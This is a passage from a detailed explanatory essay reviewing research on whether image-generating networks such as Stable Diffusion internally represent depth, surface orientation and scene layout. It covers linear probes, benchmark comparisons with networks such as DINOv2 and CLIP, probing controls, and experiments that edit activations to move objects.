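| Does B support A? | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Are they parts of one object, separated by something in front? | 84.8% | 78.4% |
| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6% | 65.5% |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion represents geometry, support, shadows and depth well, and material and occlusion less well. They add that the model might represent material and occlusion in a form that a linear classifier can't extract. Their grouping is a little generous to geometry, because the score for perpendicular planes is much closer to the score for occlusion than to the score for depth.

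Some of the questions are also easier than they sound. The depth test included only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. In the shadow test, the wrong answers paired an object with another object's shadow. A shadow usually lies next to the object that casts it, so a network could often answer correctly from nearness alone, without representing where the light comes from. One might expect such a network to produce images like Farid's cubes, whose shadows looked plausible one at a time.

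The scores were highest at low noise levels, between 20 and 360 on a scale of 1,000, and the best level for depth was 60. Most of the photograph is still visible at that level, so these scores show how well Stable Diffusion analyses an existing picture, which networks that don't generate images can also do. Chen and colleagues' results from early steps bear more directly on what the network represents while it is still generating the scene.

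### Generators that output their own depth maps

Two further studies got generators to output maps of the scene instead of pictures. The earlier one, *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem, 2023), used StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN's generator, G, makes a picture in one pass from a list of numbers, w, and is trained to make pictures that a second network mistakes for real ones. Bhattad and colleagues looked for a fixed offset, d, that they could add to w to turn any bedroom picture, G(w), into a depth map of the same bedroom, G(w + d). They found one in under two minutes, and it worked for every bedroom without changing the network's weights. Other offsets produced surface normals (the direction each surface faces) and albedo (a surface's colour without the lighting).

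They measured quality by agreement with ZoeDepth, another depth estimator. StyleGAN's average error was 0.102, against 0.124 for the specialist network Omnidata-v2. But they had chosen the offset to match ZoeDepth, which favored StyleGAN in this comparison. StyleGAN did worse than the specialists on surface normals, with an error of 0.083 against about 0.050.

Bhattad and colleagues tested whether StyleGAN could perform any image transformation if given a suitable offset. They looked for an offset that swaps the left and right halves of the picture and could not find one. This control differs from the real task because a swap moves things across the image, while a depth map leaves them in place. An arbitrary recolouring unrelated to the scene would have been a better control. Their lighting test is more persuasive. They relit 214 scenes in 16 ways, which changes the pixels but not the shapes.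 The specialist networks' estimates of surface normals shifted by 8 degrees on average, and StyleGAN's shifted much less.

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended the idea to several kinds of generator with low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + UV

A 1,280 × 1,280 weight matrix W has about 1.6 million weights. A rank-8 adapter, made of a 1,280 × 8 matrix U and an 8 × 1,280 matrix V, adds 20,480. Du and colleagues trained such adapters to make image generators output depth, surface normals, albedo or shading. The adapters increased the size of Stable Diffusion by 0.17%, and training on as few as 250 labelled images gave credible normals. The method also worked on VQGAN and StyleGAN, though not on a version of StyleGAN that made poor pictures. Adapters trained on a randomised copy of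 Stable Diffusion's network gave poor results, so the original adapters were relying on something the generator had learned.

Du and colleagues also tried linear probes for surface normals. The probes' average error was 29.1 degrees with 250 training images and still 28.2 with 16,000. Adapters trained on 4,000 images reduced the error to 20.3 degrees. Together with the middling score for perpendicular planes, this suggests that surface orientation is harder than depth to read from a single layer of Stable Diffusion. Du and colleagues think the information is spread through the network. The adapters may also compute some of it themselves, since they change every attention layer, while a probe leaves the model unchanged. Gabeur and colleagues' result with Nano Banana Pro is ambiguous in the same way, since that model learned to paint distances as colours through added training.

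### Transformer-based generators

A transformer, unlike a U-Net, keeps the same grid size throughout. Researchers can still read depth from transformer-based generators, but the depth information is distributed differently. *ReaDiT Guidance* (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 3's activations were almost identical across its last nine blocks, and got better depth maps from a single block than from ten combined.

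Combining denoising steps helped more. In *MMDiff*, Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht (2026) read depth from FLUX.1-dev, without changing its weights, as it processed photographs of rooms. With activations from four steps, they placed 95% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, compared with 82% from the last step alone. The last step may be a poor choice in this network, so this doesn't show that four steps beat the best single step. Their decoders for depth and two other tasks also have about 36 million weights in total, compared with 1,280 in one of Chen and colleagues' probes. Decoders that large can do a good part of the depth estimation themselves.

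Layout also settles early in transformers. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in the middle blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the arrangement of the main objects becomes stable within roughly the first 30% of generation.

The most careful probing study of transformer generators concerns the position of the camera. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, rendered a red and a blue sphere on a chequered floor from many directions, adjusting the camera so that the centres of the spheres always fell on the same two pixels. A probe therefore couldn't infer the viewing direction from where the spheres were in the picture. It could still use their apparent sizes and shadows, so Ding also trained a small network on measurements of these alone. The main test used camera positions well outside the range in the training data. A random guess would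 be wrong by 90 degrees on average.

| Source of the reading | Error within the range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α (transformer) | 4.5° | 6.5° |
| DiT-XL/2 (transformer) | 4.4° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (transformer) | 6.5° | 22.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | 2.1° | 7.7° |
| Measured sizes and shadows | 2.4° | 63.4° |

Within the range, the handful of measurements did as well as the generators' activations, so an ordinary probing experiment would not have shown a difference between them. Outside the range, the activations mostly continued to work while the measurements failed. This result makes it harder to dismiss what was read from the activations as a summary of a few visible cues. The depth experiments lack this kind of test.

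However, the result holds only for simple scenes. When Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, the probe of PixArt-α failed outside the range. With scanned household objects, errors outside the range exceeded 90 degrees for both diffusion transformers, although Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better. The test shows that the probe generalises, but it doesn't show that the generators do, because they may have seen similar viewpoints during their own training.

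### What a successful probe leaves open

There is strong evidence that depth can be decoded from a generator's activations for ordinary scenes. The evidence is strongest for Stable Diffusion, where a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover depth. It is less clear whether the activations encode distance itself or picture cues that vary with it. Ding makes this point about viewing direction, noting that any cue that changed with the camera in the same way in every scene would produce the same pattern in the activations.

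*We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) argues that the network's actual function is to predict its training target, such as the noise, and that a meaningful internal representation of the image is only a by-product. It starts from the observation that activations are most useful for other vision tasks somewhere in the middle of the network and less useful towards the end. Even a by-product could be an intermediate step in producing the output. Du and colleagues say they don't know how generators use the depth and normals that the adapters recover. Chen and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion's activations to test whether it uses its depth information.

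## Whether depth can be read from any good image representation

A sceptic can accept that probes read depth from image generators and still deny that the generators represent scenes. The objection has three steps:

1. The distance of a point correlates with features of the picture around it, such as how high it is in the frame.
2. Any network that encodes pictures well therefore carries information about distance, whatever task it learned.
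3. So a successful depth probe shows that a generator encodes pictures well, and shows nothing about a model of the scene.

Researchers have tested the claims about correlation and about other networks fairly directly, though mostly for other purposes. Both claims are partly right. Even if we accept both, the conclusion is too strong, but depth probes are weaker evidence than they first appear.

### How pictures give depth away

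The clearest demonstration that a network can get depth from a simple feature of the picture comes from van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*. They studied MonoDepth, a network that estimates depth in footage from a car. Two cues could tell it the distance Z of another car on the road:

Z = f·H/h  or  Z = f·Y/y

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the other car's true height, h is its height in the picture, Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is how far below the horizon the tyres meet the road in the picture. The second formula is the painter's horizon rule again. If f = 700, a car 1.5 metres tall that is 70 pixels high in the picture is 700 × 1.5/70 = 15 metres away. If the camera is 1.65 metres above the road and the tyres are 77 pixels below the horizon, the second formula also gives 15 metres.

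In an ordinary photograph, a car's size and position indicate the same distance, so van Dijk and de Croon edited images to test the two cues separately. They cut cars out of some frames and pasted them into others at up to three times the original distance. In one set they changed both size and position, in another only the position, and in a third only the size. When only the position changed, MonoDepth still estimated the distance, though it put the cars slightly too far away and its estimates varied more. When only the size changed, its distance estimates stayed the same.

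The shortcut caused predictable errors. When van Dijk and de Croon imitated a tilting camera by cropping the frames higher or lower, the horizon implied by MonoDepth's depth map moved only about 0.7 pixels for each pixel the real horizon moved, which shifted the model's distance estimates. When they pasted a fridge or a dog onto the road, the depth map often showed bare road where the object was.

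This matters for probes because Chen and colleagues took their depth labels from a depth network, MiDaS. If MiDaS also relies on height in the frame, a probe that reads only height would match its labels both on level ground, where height is a good guide to depth, and on a hillside, where it is misleading. The shared mistake would then be scored as a success. MiDaS may well depend less on height than MonoDepth does, since it was trained on several image collections rather than only on images from a car-mounted camera. Studies that use measured distances avoid the labelling network's mistakes, and Stable Diffusion does well in those too. But a probe could still do well in those studies by reading height, because the near floor is also at the bottom of the picture in real rooms.

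*DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 networks on six cues that people use to judge depth: height relative to the horizon, shadows, occlusion, converging lines, the known sizes of objects, and the way texture gets finer with distance. For the texture task, the researchers rendered patterned planes and flipped the images at random so that height in the image would not indicate distance. The networks whose activations gave better answers about the cues also gave better depth estimates. Stable Diffusion was among the top five, but no network did consistently well on all six cues. Further training on the cue tasks alone improved depth estimation.

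The result supports the sceptic's claim that depth comes from cues, but it also shows that "features of the picture" has to cover more than surface statistics. Height in the frame is clearly a surface statistic. The size task, however, requires a network to judge which of two objects is larger in three dimensions, regardless of how large each looks, and that takes some knowledge of how big cars and people are. Occlusion requires working out which of two surfaces continues behind the other. A network that combined all six cues well would be doing much of what people mean by perceiving a scene.

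### Which networks carry depth

If depth can be read from any good image representation, it should be readable from networks trained in very different ways. El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, often called Probe3D. They trained the same kind of probe on each network's activations. The probe was a small convolutional network that combined several layers, because they saw no reason why a network should store depth linearly or in one place. They tested it on rooms scanned with a depth camera and on photographs of single objects.

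The scores below are the percentage of pixels where the probe's depth estimate was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. For objects, El Banani and colleagues rescaled depth to run from the nearest point to the farthest, so scores can't be compared between the two columns.

| Network | What it learned to do | Rooms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match its own descriptions of altered and partly masked pictures | 93.4 | 68.8 |
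| DeiT III | Name the object in a picture | 86.9 | 59.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Generate pictures | 82.6 | 51.9 |
| MiDaS | Estimate depth | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| CLIP (convolutional) | Match pictures to captions | 78.1 | 45.2 |
| MAE | Fill in masked parts of pictures | 67.9 | 36.3 |
| CLIP (transformer) | Match pictures to captions | 52.1 | 25.0 |

This table gives the sceptic considerable support. A probe recovered depth better from DeiT III, which is not usually thought to model scenes, than from Stable Diffusion. A model evidently doesn't need to generate images to encode their depth. MiDaS's ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because its score comes from a new probe on its internal activations, not from its own depth maps.

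Stable Diffusion did better on surface orientation. In rooms, its probe got within 11.25 degrees of the true direction for 58.3% of pixels, compared with 62.0% for DINOv2 and 39.6% for the classifier DeiT III. Even if the comparison with the classifier is a reason to dismiss the depth result, the orientation result would need another explanation.

CLIP is the main problem for the claim about "any" network, because its image encoder is excellent for recognising what a picture shows but poor for depth. Many systems rely on it for recognition. (Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, but these scores are for the image encoder.) El Banani and colleagues judged that the transformer version had learned only rough regularities, such as that floor pixels are close. Its depth maps were plainly wrong on objects, where such regularities help less.

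The researchers could not say exactly why. The training data was not the cause, since a version of CLIP trained on LAION, the collection of captioned images that Stable Diffusion learned from, did just as badly. Switching from a transformer to a convolutional network raised CLIP's score by about 26 points but did not help DeiT III. The researchers suspect that the training task is responsible, in some combination with the architecture. The networks also differ in the size and quality of their training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one of these factors.

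How badly CLIP does at depth depends on how much detail is tested. When Zhan and colleagues tested only which of two regions was farther away, a large version of CLIP scored 99.2%, against 99.6% for Stable Diffusion and 99.7% for DINOv2. The sceptic's claim that depth can be read from any good image representation therefore seems nearly right for the rough depth order of a room, but detailed distances seem harder to recover.

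The ranking of models also changes with the property being tested. *ImageNet3D* (2024), a collection of photographs annotated with the three-dimensional pose of objects, was used to test how well a linear probe can read which way an object is facing. DINOv2 came first by a wide margin and MAE came second, although MAE was near the bottom in El Banani and colleagues' depth test. There may be no single quality that makes a representation good at encoding every property of a scene.

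### The same object from another side

El Banani and colleagues also tested whether activations stay consistent when the camera moves. They took the activations at a point in one photograph of an object and looked for the most similar activations in a second photograph of it. If a network represented the object itself, the best match for the tip of a toy dinosaur's tail in the first photograph should be the tip of its tail in the second.

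This worked for small changes of viewpoint. For larger ones, Stable Diffusion fell from among the best networks to among the worst. It made systematic mistakes on chairs, matching legs with legs and seat corners with seat corners, but often choosing the wrong leg or corner. El Banani and colleagues think its activations combine what a part is with where it appears in the picture, as in "the chair leg on the right", which is a different leg in a photograph taken from behind. They conclude that the networks are consistent across similar views but not in three dimensions, and suggest that they may simply be good "image models".

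The chair legs are evidence against a full three-dimensional model, but poor matching in general is not, because depth is distance from the viewer and can change between views. If a table corner is 2 metres away in one photograph and 4 in the other, a network that represents depth correctly should have different activations for it in the two pictures. A generator making one still picture also never has to match two views. It could work out where everything is relative to the camera without having a description of the chair that holds from other viewpoints.

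*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) makes the related criticism that depth and consistency across views are indirect measures, and not necessarily the best ones for comparing different families of networks. It instead probes video models directly for three-dimensional properties. For the dispute about still images, though, the depth of the visible surfaces is a reasonable thing to test, since it is most of the three-dimensional information needed to make a picture.

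### Whether the probe did the work

A high score can come from the probe instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that, in the extreme case where the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task from them.

They studied language, where the task was to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on from the activations of a network called ELMo. To measure how much a probe could do by itself, they invented a control task. Every word in the vocabulary got a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be label 12 and "runs" always label 3. Grammar is no help with this, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

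selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two scored almost the same on the real task, but the hidden-layer probe could have got much of its score by memorising words.

The same experiments show why a randomised network is a weak control. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors through layers with random weights. A linear probe of the output labelled 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. The random layers had preserved each word's identity, which the probe could use to label it. Selectivity was 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for the trained one, so the similar accuracies don't show that the trained layer had learned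 hardly anything about grammar.

So a randomised network's score depends heavily on how well it happens to preserve its input. In Stable Diffusion, random weights may scramble a picture so thoroughly that a linear probe can recover little information of any kind. That may partly explain why a randomised copy had a depth error of 0.95, against 0.47 for the trained network. A network trained to name dog breeds would probably beat the randomised copy too. The comparison shows that training mattered, but it doesn't show whether the trained network represents the scene or only represents the picture well, which is the distinction the sceptic cares about.

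A researcher could adapt control tasks to images by giving each kind of object a random "distance", such as 3 for every chair and 7 for every bed, and training the depth probe on those labels. If the probe did well, some of its success with real depth might come from recognising beds and relying on where they usually are in a room. Giving each grid cell a random distance would similarly test how much the probe relies on position. Chen and colleagues' probe has at most 1,280 weights, so it has less capacity to learn such associations than the decoders with millions of weights that others have used on newer generators.

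*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probing needs controls but objects to control tasks because the ideal solver of one is a pure memoriser, so the task is not much like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that random labels leave nothing in the activations for a probe to use. Control tasks are still a standard baseline, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as one. Low selectivity is best treated as a warning about the probe, since it doesn't prove that the network lacks the property.

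El Banani and colleagues' comparison is a more useful control here. Although their probe was non-linear, which could be a weakness, they used the same kind on every network. It did not produce good depth maps from CLIP, which suggests that it cannot produce them from just any representation that preserves the picture's contents.

### Depth in an unfinished picture

The timing of Chen and colleagues' result might seem to be the best answer to the sceptic. They read the hotel room's layout at step 5, when there was hardly an image for a representation to describe.

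MiDaS's failure on the same noisy picture adds little evidence, because MiDaS was trained on ordinary photographs. TRACER, which was used in the same way to look for the main object, has the same limitation. So does the image decoder, which turns latents into pictures but was trained only on finished latents, not half-denoised ones. Stable Diffusion's denoising network, by contrast, was trained on noise of every strength.

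A fair control would be a depth estimator that is also trained on noisy images. It could learn to recover measured depth from photographs with as much noise added as remains at step 5. It should also receive the prompt, because Stable Diffusion had it, and the words "hotel room" alone suggest a bed, a floor and a far wall. If this estimator did as well as the probe, the early layout would show that Stable Diffusion is good at analysing noisy pictures, which its training rewards.

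A sufficiently good estimator could probably recover depth from the noisy latent, the noise level and the prompt. The activations at step 5 are computed from those inputs, so anything a probe finds in the activations was in principle available from the inputs too. The important question is how much computation it takes to extract. Depth is more obviously useful to a network at step 5, when it is hard to extract and the picture still needs a layout, than at the end, so computing it early is some evidence that the network uses it. But the network may instead form a good guess at the finished picture, with depth as a by-product, as it is when DINOv2 processes a photograph.

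Experiments on photographs fit the sceptic's account slightly better. Like Zhan and colleagues, El Banani and colleagues got their best results from Stable Diffusion when they added little noise to the pictures.

### Generators as depth estimators

A different reply is that generators are too good at depth for that ability to be an accident of how they encode images. The evidence comes from tests in which researchers either train a generator further to output depth or just ask it for a depth map.

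In an early example, Marigold's developers retrained the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn photographs into depth maps and got a competitive depth estimator. But a depth estimator doesn't have to start from a generator. Danier and colleagues note that recent general-purpose depth estimators start either from networks like DINOv2 or from generators, and then learn from very large collections of depth data. On one set of room photographs, Di and colleagues found an average error of 4.5% for Depth Anything V2 (built on DINOv2), 4.6% for Lotus-2 (built on an image generator) and 6.0% for Marigold. Depth Anything V2 and Lotus-2 were about equally accurate despite their very different starting points, as the sceptic would expect.

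Gabeur and colleagues have the most impressive result of this kind. Vision Banana, their tuned version of Nano Banana Pro, estimated distance to within a factor of 1.25 for an average of 92.9% of pixels, against 91.8% for Depth Anything 3. This time the estimates were in metres, with no fitting of scale afterwards. Depth Anything 3 also received the camera's focal length and related settings, while Vision Banana had to judge absolute size from the picture alone, which is hard to do without knowing roughly how big doors and chairs are.

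Vision Banana leads on average, but not on every dataset. Depth Anything 3 scored higher on NYU (rooms), 0.963 to 0.948, and on KITTI (driving), 0.953 to 0.915. Vision Banana scored higher on ETH3D, 0.935 to 0.917, and on the indoor part of DIODE, 0.917 to 0.838. Without DIODE, Depth Anything 3 has the higher average, 0.944 to 0.933. On nuScenes, another set of driving scenes, Vision Banana scored only 0.643, while UniK3D, a different specialist, scored 0.840. A tuned generator can match the specialists, but whether it beats them depends on the images tested.

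Some tuning was unavoidable, because Vision Banana outputs distances as colours in a code that no generator would hit upon unprompted. The code first converts a distance d in metres to a number between 0 and 1:

1 − 1/(1 + d/10)²

That number then determines a colour on a fixed path from black to white along the edges of the colour cube. Distances from 1 to 2 metres take up 13% of the path, while those from 10 to 11 metres take up only about 2%, so nearby distances get finer gradations. The tuning examples had to teach the model at least this colour code.

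The model may have learned more than that from the depth examples. They all came from rendering engines, which supply perfect distances, and even a small share of a very large training run can include many pictures. A better test would be to train another large network, one that had never learned to generate images, on the same examples. If it also matched the specialists, the examples, or large image networks in general, would explain the result. Du and colleagues' adapters are some evidence that generators already contain depth information, at least older ones, since the adapters needed only a few hundred labelled images and worked poorly on a randomised network.

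### Asking for a depth map

Di and colleagues tested generators without tuning them. They gave each one a photograph and asked for a greyscale depth map in which brighter meant closer. Their benchmark, ProbeGen, used 500 random pictures from each dataset. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true distance, after fitting scale and shift, so placing a point at 4 metres instead of 5 counts as a 20% error.

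| System | NYUv2 (rooms) | ScanNet (rooms) | DIODE (mixed) | KITTI (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (specialist) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |
| Lotus-2 (retrained generator) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| Marigold (retrained generator) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 20.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 17.1 | 8.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 16.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 12.3 | 11.8 | 34.9 | 17.7 |
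| Seedream-4.5 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 23.2 | 23.4 |

On images of rooms, most of the untuned generators except Qwen-Edit made errors more than twice as large as the best specialist's, though their depth maps were still recognisable. Di and colleagues explain that Qwen-Edit's training had included depth estimation, so they treat its scores as those of a nearly supervised system. They can't rule out similar training for the proprietary generators, whose data is secret.

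Gabeur and colleagues tuned Nano Banana Pro to make Vision Banana, so comparing the two models gives a rough idea of what tuning added. Nano Banana Pro's error was 12.3% on NYUv2 and 17.7% on KITTI, while Vision Banana's was 8.1% and 10.7%. Different teams tested the two models, using different pictures and prompts, but the untuned model did worse even with the advantage of a fitted scale. Tuning either taught the model something about depth or taught it to draw precisely what it could already estimate.

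The same gap is clearer for surface orientation. None of the untuned generators could produce an accurate map of surface directions on request, though some drew maps that looked convincing. After tuning, Vision Banana slightly beat Lotus-2 on average over four datasets. Di and colleagues suggest that the untuned models may not have followed the colour code, or may have seen few such maps in training.

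An image generator's failure to produce a depth map on request is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the depth information. Seedream-5.0 and FLUX.2-dev produced no usable depth maps, and earlier GPT-Image models tended to redraw the scene instead of converting it. But when Di and colleagues asked GPT-Image-2 to outline an object, a large part of the difficulty came from the instruction. The model's score rose from 24.6 to 52.5 once the prompt specified white for the object and black for everything else.

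Generators looked best against specialist models on unfamiliar kinds of picture, but this evidence comes from segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to a described object) rather than depth. On ordinary photographs from the RefCOCO dataset, the best specialist averaged an overlap of 79.4% and Nano Banana Pro 70.7%, although that specialist had trained on the benchmark. On manga, Nano Banana Pro scored 55.9% and the best specialist 18.0%, but FLUX.2-dev, another generator, scored only 9.2%. On paintings, Nano Banana 2 led by 82.5% to 75.5%.

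This is good evidence of a broad image representation that can be used to find a character's coat in a drawing as well as in a photograph. It provides little evidence about depth, because someone can outline a coat without knowing how far away it is. Di and colleagues did not test depth on manga or paintings. If generators still estimated depth accurately on those images while specialist models did not, their accuracy would be harder to attribute to regularities of photographs.

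### How much a depth probe is worth

Depth can also be read from networks that only analyse pictures, such as DINOv2, so the sceptic is right that a successful depth probe does not set image generators apart. The probe may still be evidence that a generator represents the depth of a scene, because DINOv2 may represent it too.

The results from other networks change how surprising a successful depth probe should be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator with a model of the scene would pass the probe 95% of the time, and one with only a good encoding of pictures would pass 80% of the time. Someone who started at even odds should then raise their probability of a scene model only to 95/(95 + 80), or 54%. If the second figure were 30%, they should raise it to 76%. DeiT III's success is a reason to set the second figure high, while the failure of CLIP's transformer version on detailed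 depth is a reason to set it lower. Success on a coarse question, such as which region is farther, should hardly change anyone's estimate.

Harder tests would be more informative, particularly ones in which the usual cues no longer track distance. Ding's spheres were such a test for camera position, because predictions from size and shadow measurements failed outside the training range while those from most of the generators' activations still worked. For depth, a researcher could train a probe on ordinary rooms and then test it on steep hillsides, views from tilted cameras and rooms with a chair the size of a house. A probe that had learned to use height in the frame would fail much as MonoDepth did.

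Even a perfect score on those pictures would not distinguish the generator from an image-analysis model that passed the same test. Unlike DINOv2, however, a generator makes pictures, so its depth signal could help determine where the bed goes. A researcher can test this by changing the signal and checking whether the bed moves.

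## Whether the generator uses its depth and layout information

The probe in the toy network gave no weight to the second activation. If the later layers use only that activation, the probe still recovers distance from the other two. But the edit that raised the probe's reading at the foot of the bed from 1 to 5 does not change the picture, because it leaves the second activation unchanged.

Real cases are likely to be messier. A probe might add up several features that vary with distance, and the network could use each feature without using the sum. Editing the network's activations to change the probe's reading would still change the picture, much as swapping the imaginary collage-maker's scraps did.

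### Moving the object in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues tried to move the main object in each of their 371 test pictures by editing activations:

1. They took TRACER's outline of the object and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and again vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide.
2. They restarted generation with the same prompt and starting noise, and paused the network at a self-attention layer.
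3. They adjusted the activations until the probe reported the shifted outline, put them back and let the network continue.
4. They did this in the self-attention layers of the U-Net's second half for the first five steps, left the other ten steps alone, and ran TRACER on the new picture.

The adjustment uses gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the activations a change:

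a ← a − η · ∂L(p(a), d′)/∂a

L measures the mismatch between the probe's output p(a) and the shifted map d′, and η sets the size of each adjustment. Because the probe is linear, the gradient at each cell points along the probe's weights, as the edit in the toy network did. Chen and colleagues used a variant of this update called Adam, which rescales the change to each activation separately, so their edits deviated somewhat from that direction.

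For depth, they shifted the whole MiDaS map in the same way and filled the gap with the values at its edge. They edited all 16 self-attention layers, but only for the first three steps. Editing more steps made little difference in either experiment. The table gives medians over five shifts of each picture.

| | Original picture | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the shifted outline (Dice, higher is better) | 0.46 | 0.69 |
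| Difference from the shifted depth map (RMSE, lower is better) | 1.02 | 0.63 |

The original pictures score as high as 0.46 because a large object overlaps its own shifted outline. A square object 300 pixels wide, moved 105 pixels both horizontally and vertically, still covers 195 × 195 pixels of its old position, which gives a Dice coefficient of 0.42. The rise to 0.69 is good evidence that the edited activations help determine where the object goes, because an edit that only disrupted the network would not consistently move objects to the positions the researchers chose.

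### Position and depth

However, moving an outline is a two-dimensional change, which the collage-maker could make by moving scraps of paper. Shifting the depth map is not a much better test, because the whole map slides across the picture and every object keeps its depth and size. A network with only a flat plan of which region goes where could pass both tests.

The outline test can reward the wrong behaviour. By the painter's horizon rule, an object should look half as tall when its base moves from 200 to 100 pixels below the horizon, but the shifted outline kept its original size. Unless the horizon moved too, a generator that respected perspective would have scored worse than one that moved the object up the image without shrinking it.

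Chen and colleagues came closer to testing depth in a smaller experiment. They copied an object's depth map to a place beside the original, then made the copy more and more distant. A second object appeared there and seemed to recede. But the researchers shrank the distant copy in the depth map themselves, because it would have looked wrong at the same size as the original. The network therefore did not have to determine how much smaller the object should be.

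In some of these pictures the distant object also became blurred, as it would in a photograph focused on the foreground. The depth map contained no blur, so this is the experiment's best sign that the depth values affected the picture. The sign is still weak, because small objects in the background of photographs are often blurred, and the object's smaller outline alone could have caused the effect. The researchers had to edit each map by hand and did not score the results.

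### Activations that never occur naturally

Another worry is that an edit can produce combinations of activations that the network would never produce by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network in which such an edit seems to confirm a false explanation.

Their network has four activations feeding three units, and it answers "A" if any unit is active. The third unit is active only if a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄ is above zero. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), so no natural input activates the third unit. To turn a B into an A, a researcher might add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit's value is

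0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5

The other two units stay inactive. The network outputs "A", as the researcher predicted, but only because of a unit that isn't used to recognise real As.

Grant and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods moved activations outside their natural range. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid. The shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, and researchers can reduce the risk by keeping edits close to natural activations and testing them in many contexts.

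Chen and colleagues did not report how far their edited activations were from natural ones. Stopping the edits early reduces this concern, because the network ran at least ten of the 15 steps without edits and built a coherent picture around the moved object in those steps. It remains uncertain whether the edit moved the object through the mechanism that normally places it.

The shape of the region where natural activations lie may also matter. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared edits along a straight line with edits that followed the curve of this region. The straight edits left the region and produced unnatural outputs, while the curved edits produced outputs close to the networks' normal behaviour. Edits along a linear probe's weights also follow a straight line.

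*DiffusionBrowser* (2025) describes a tool that decodes depth maps during generation and lets a user steer the result by changing them. Drastic changes, such as removing half of the depth map, often failed. The possible causes listed in the paper include unnatural activations and the small generator's limited 3D capabilities.

### Changing depth alone

A decisive experiment would change only the network's representation of an object's depth and let the network determine the rest of the image. Suppose a generated room contains a chair 1 metre tall and 4 metres away, partly hiding a table 6 metres away. If the camera is 1.6 metres above the floor and has a focal length of 500 pixels, the chair is 125 pixels tall and its feet are 200 pixels below the horizon. The researcher edits the activations until the probe's depth estimate for the chair is 8 metres, without specifying the chair's outline.

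If the generator uses depth to construct the scene, the chair's feet should rise to 100 pixels below the horizon and the chair should shrink to about 63 pixels. The table should now hide part of the chair, and the shadow should shrink and move with the feet. If the chair stays where it is and turns pale and blurry, the edit has only changed the chair's appearance to suggest distance. The researcher should also check that the edited activations resemble those from pictures that really have a chair at 8 metres.

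Pandey, Hold-Geoffroy and colleagues did part of this in *Diffusion Handles* (2023). They estimated the depth of a picture, attached the generator's activations to the resulting three-dimensional surfaces, and moved or turned one object in that space. Then they projected the activations back onto the flat grid and used them to guide a new run of the generator. The edited pictures had plausible perspective, occlusion, lighting and shadows.

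However, the perspective and occlusion came largely from the method itself. The projection made distant objects smaller, and where two surfaces overlapped, the program kept the nearer one. The generator supplied only the lighting and shadows. These results are encouraging, but a shadow can look right if the generator simply darkens the ground beside the object's new position. Pandey and colleagues also used a version of Stable Diffusion that takes a depth map as input, and gave it the edited map. Their results therefore can't show whether the ordinary version relies on the depth in its own activations.

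### Doors on churches

Experiments on an older kind of generator give clearer evidence about objects. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied GANs that each made pictures of one kind of place, such as churches or conference rooms. They looked for units (single channels of a layer's activations) that were active where a particular kind of object appeared. Then they forced sets of units on or off and measured the average effect:

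effect = average amount of the object with the units on − average amount with them off

In a conference-room generator, turning off 20 of a layer's 512 units, chosen to target people, curtains or windows, removed most of the targeted objects. When the targets were tables or chairs, they shrank but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest the generator had learned that a conference room must have chairs. In another test, turning off 20 units associated with visual glitches made pictures more realistic, but turning off 20 random units did not.

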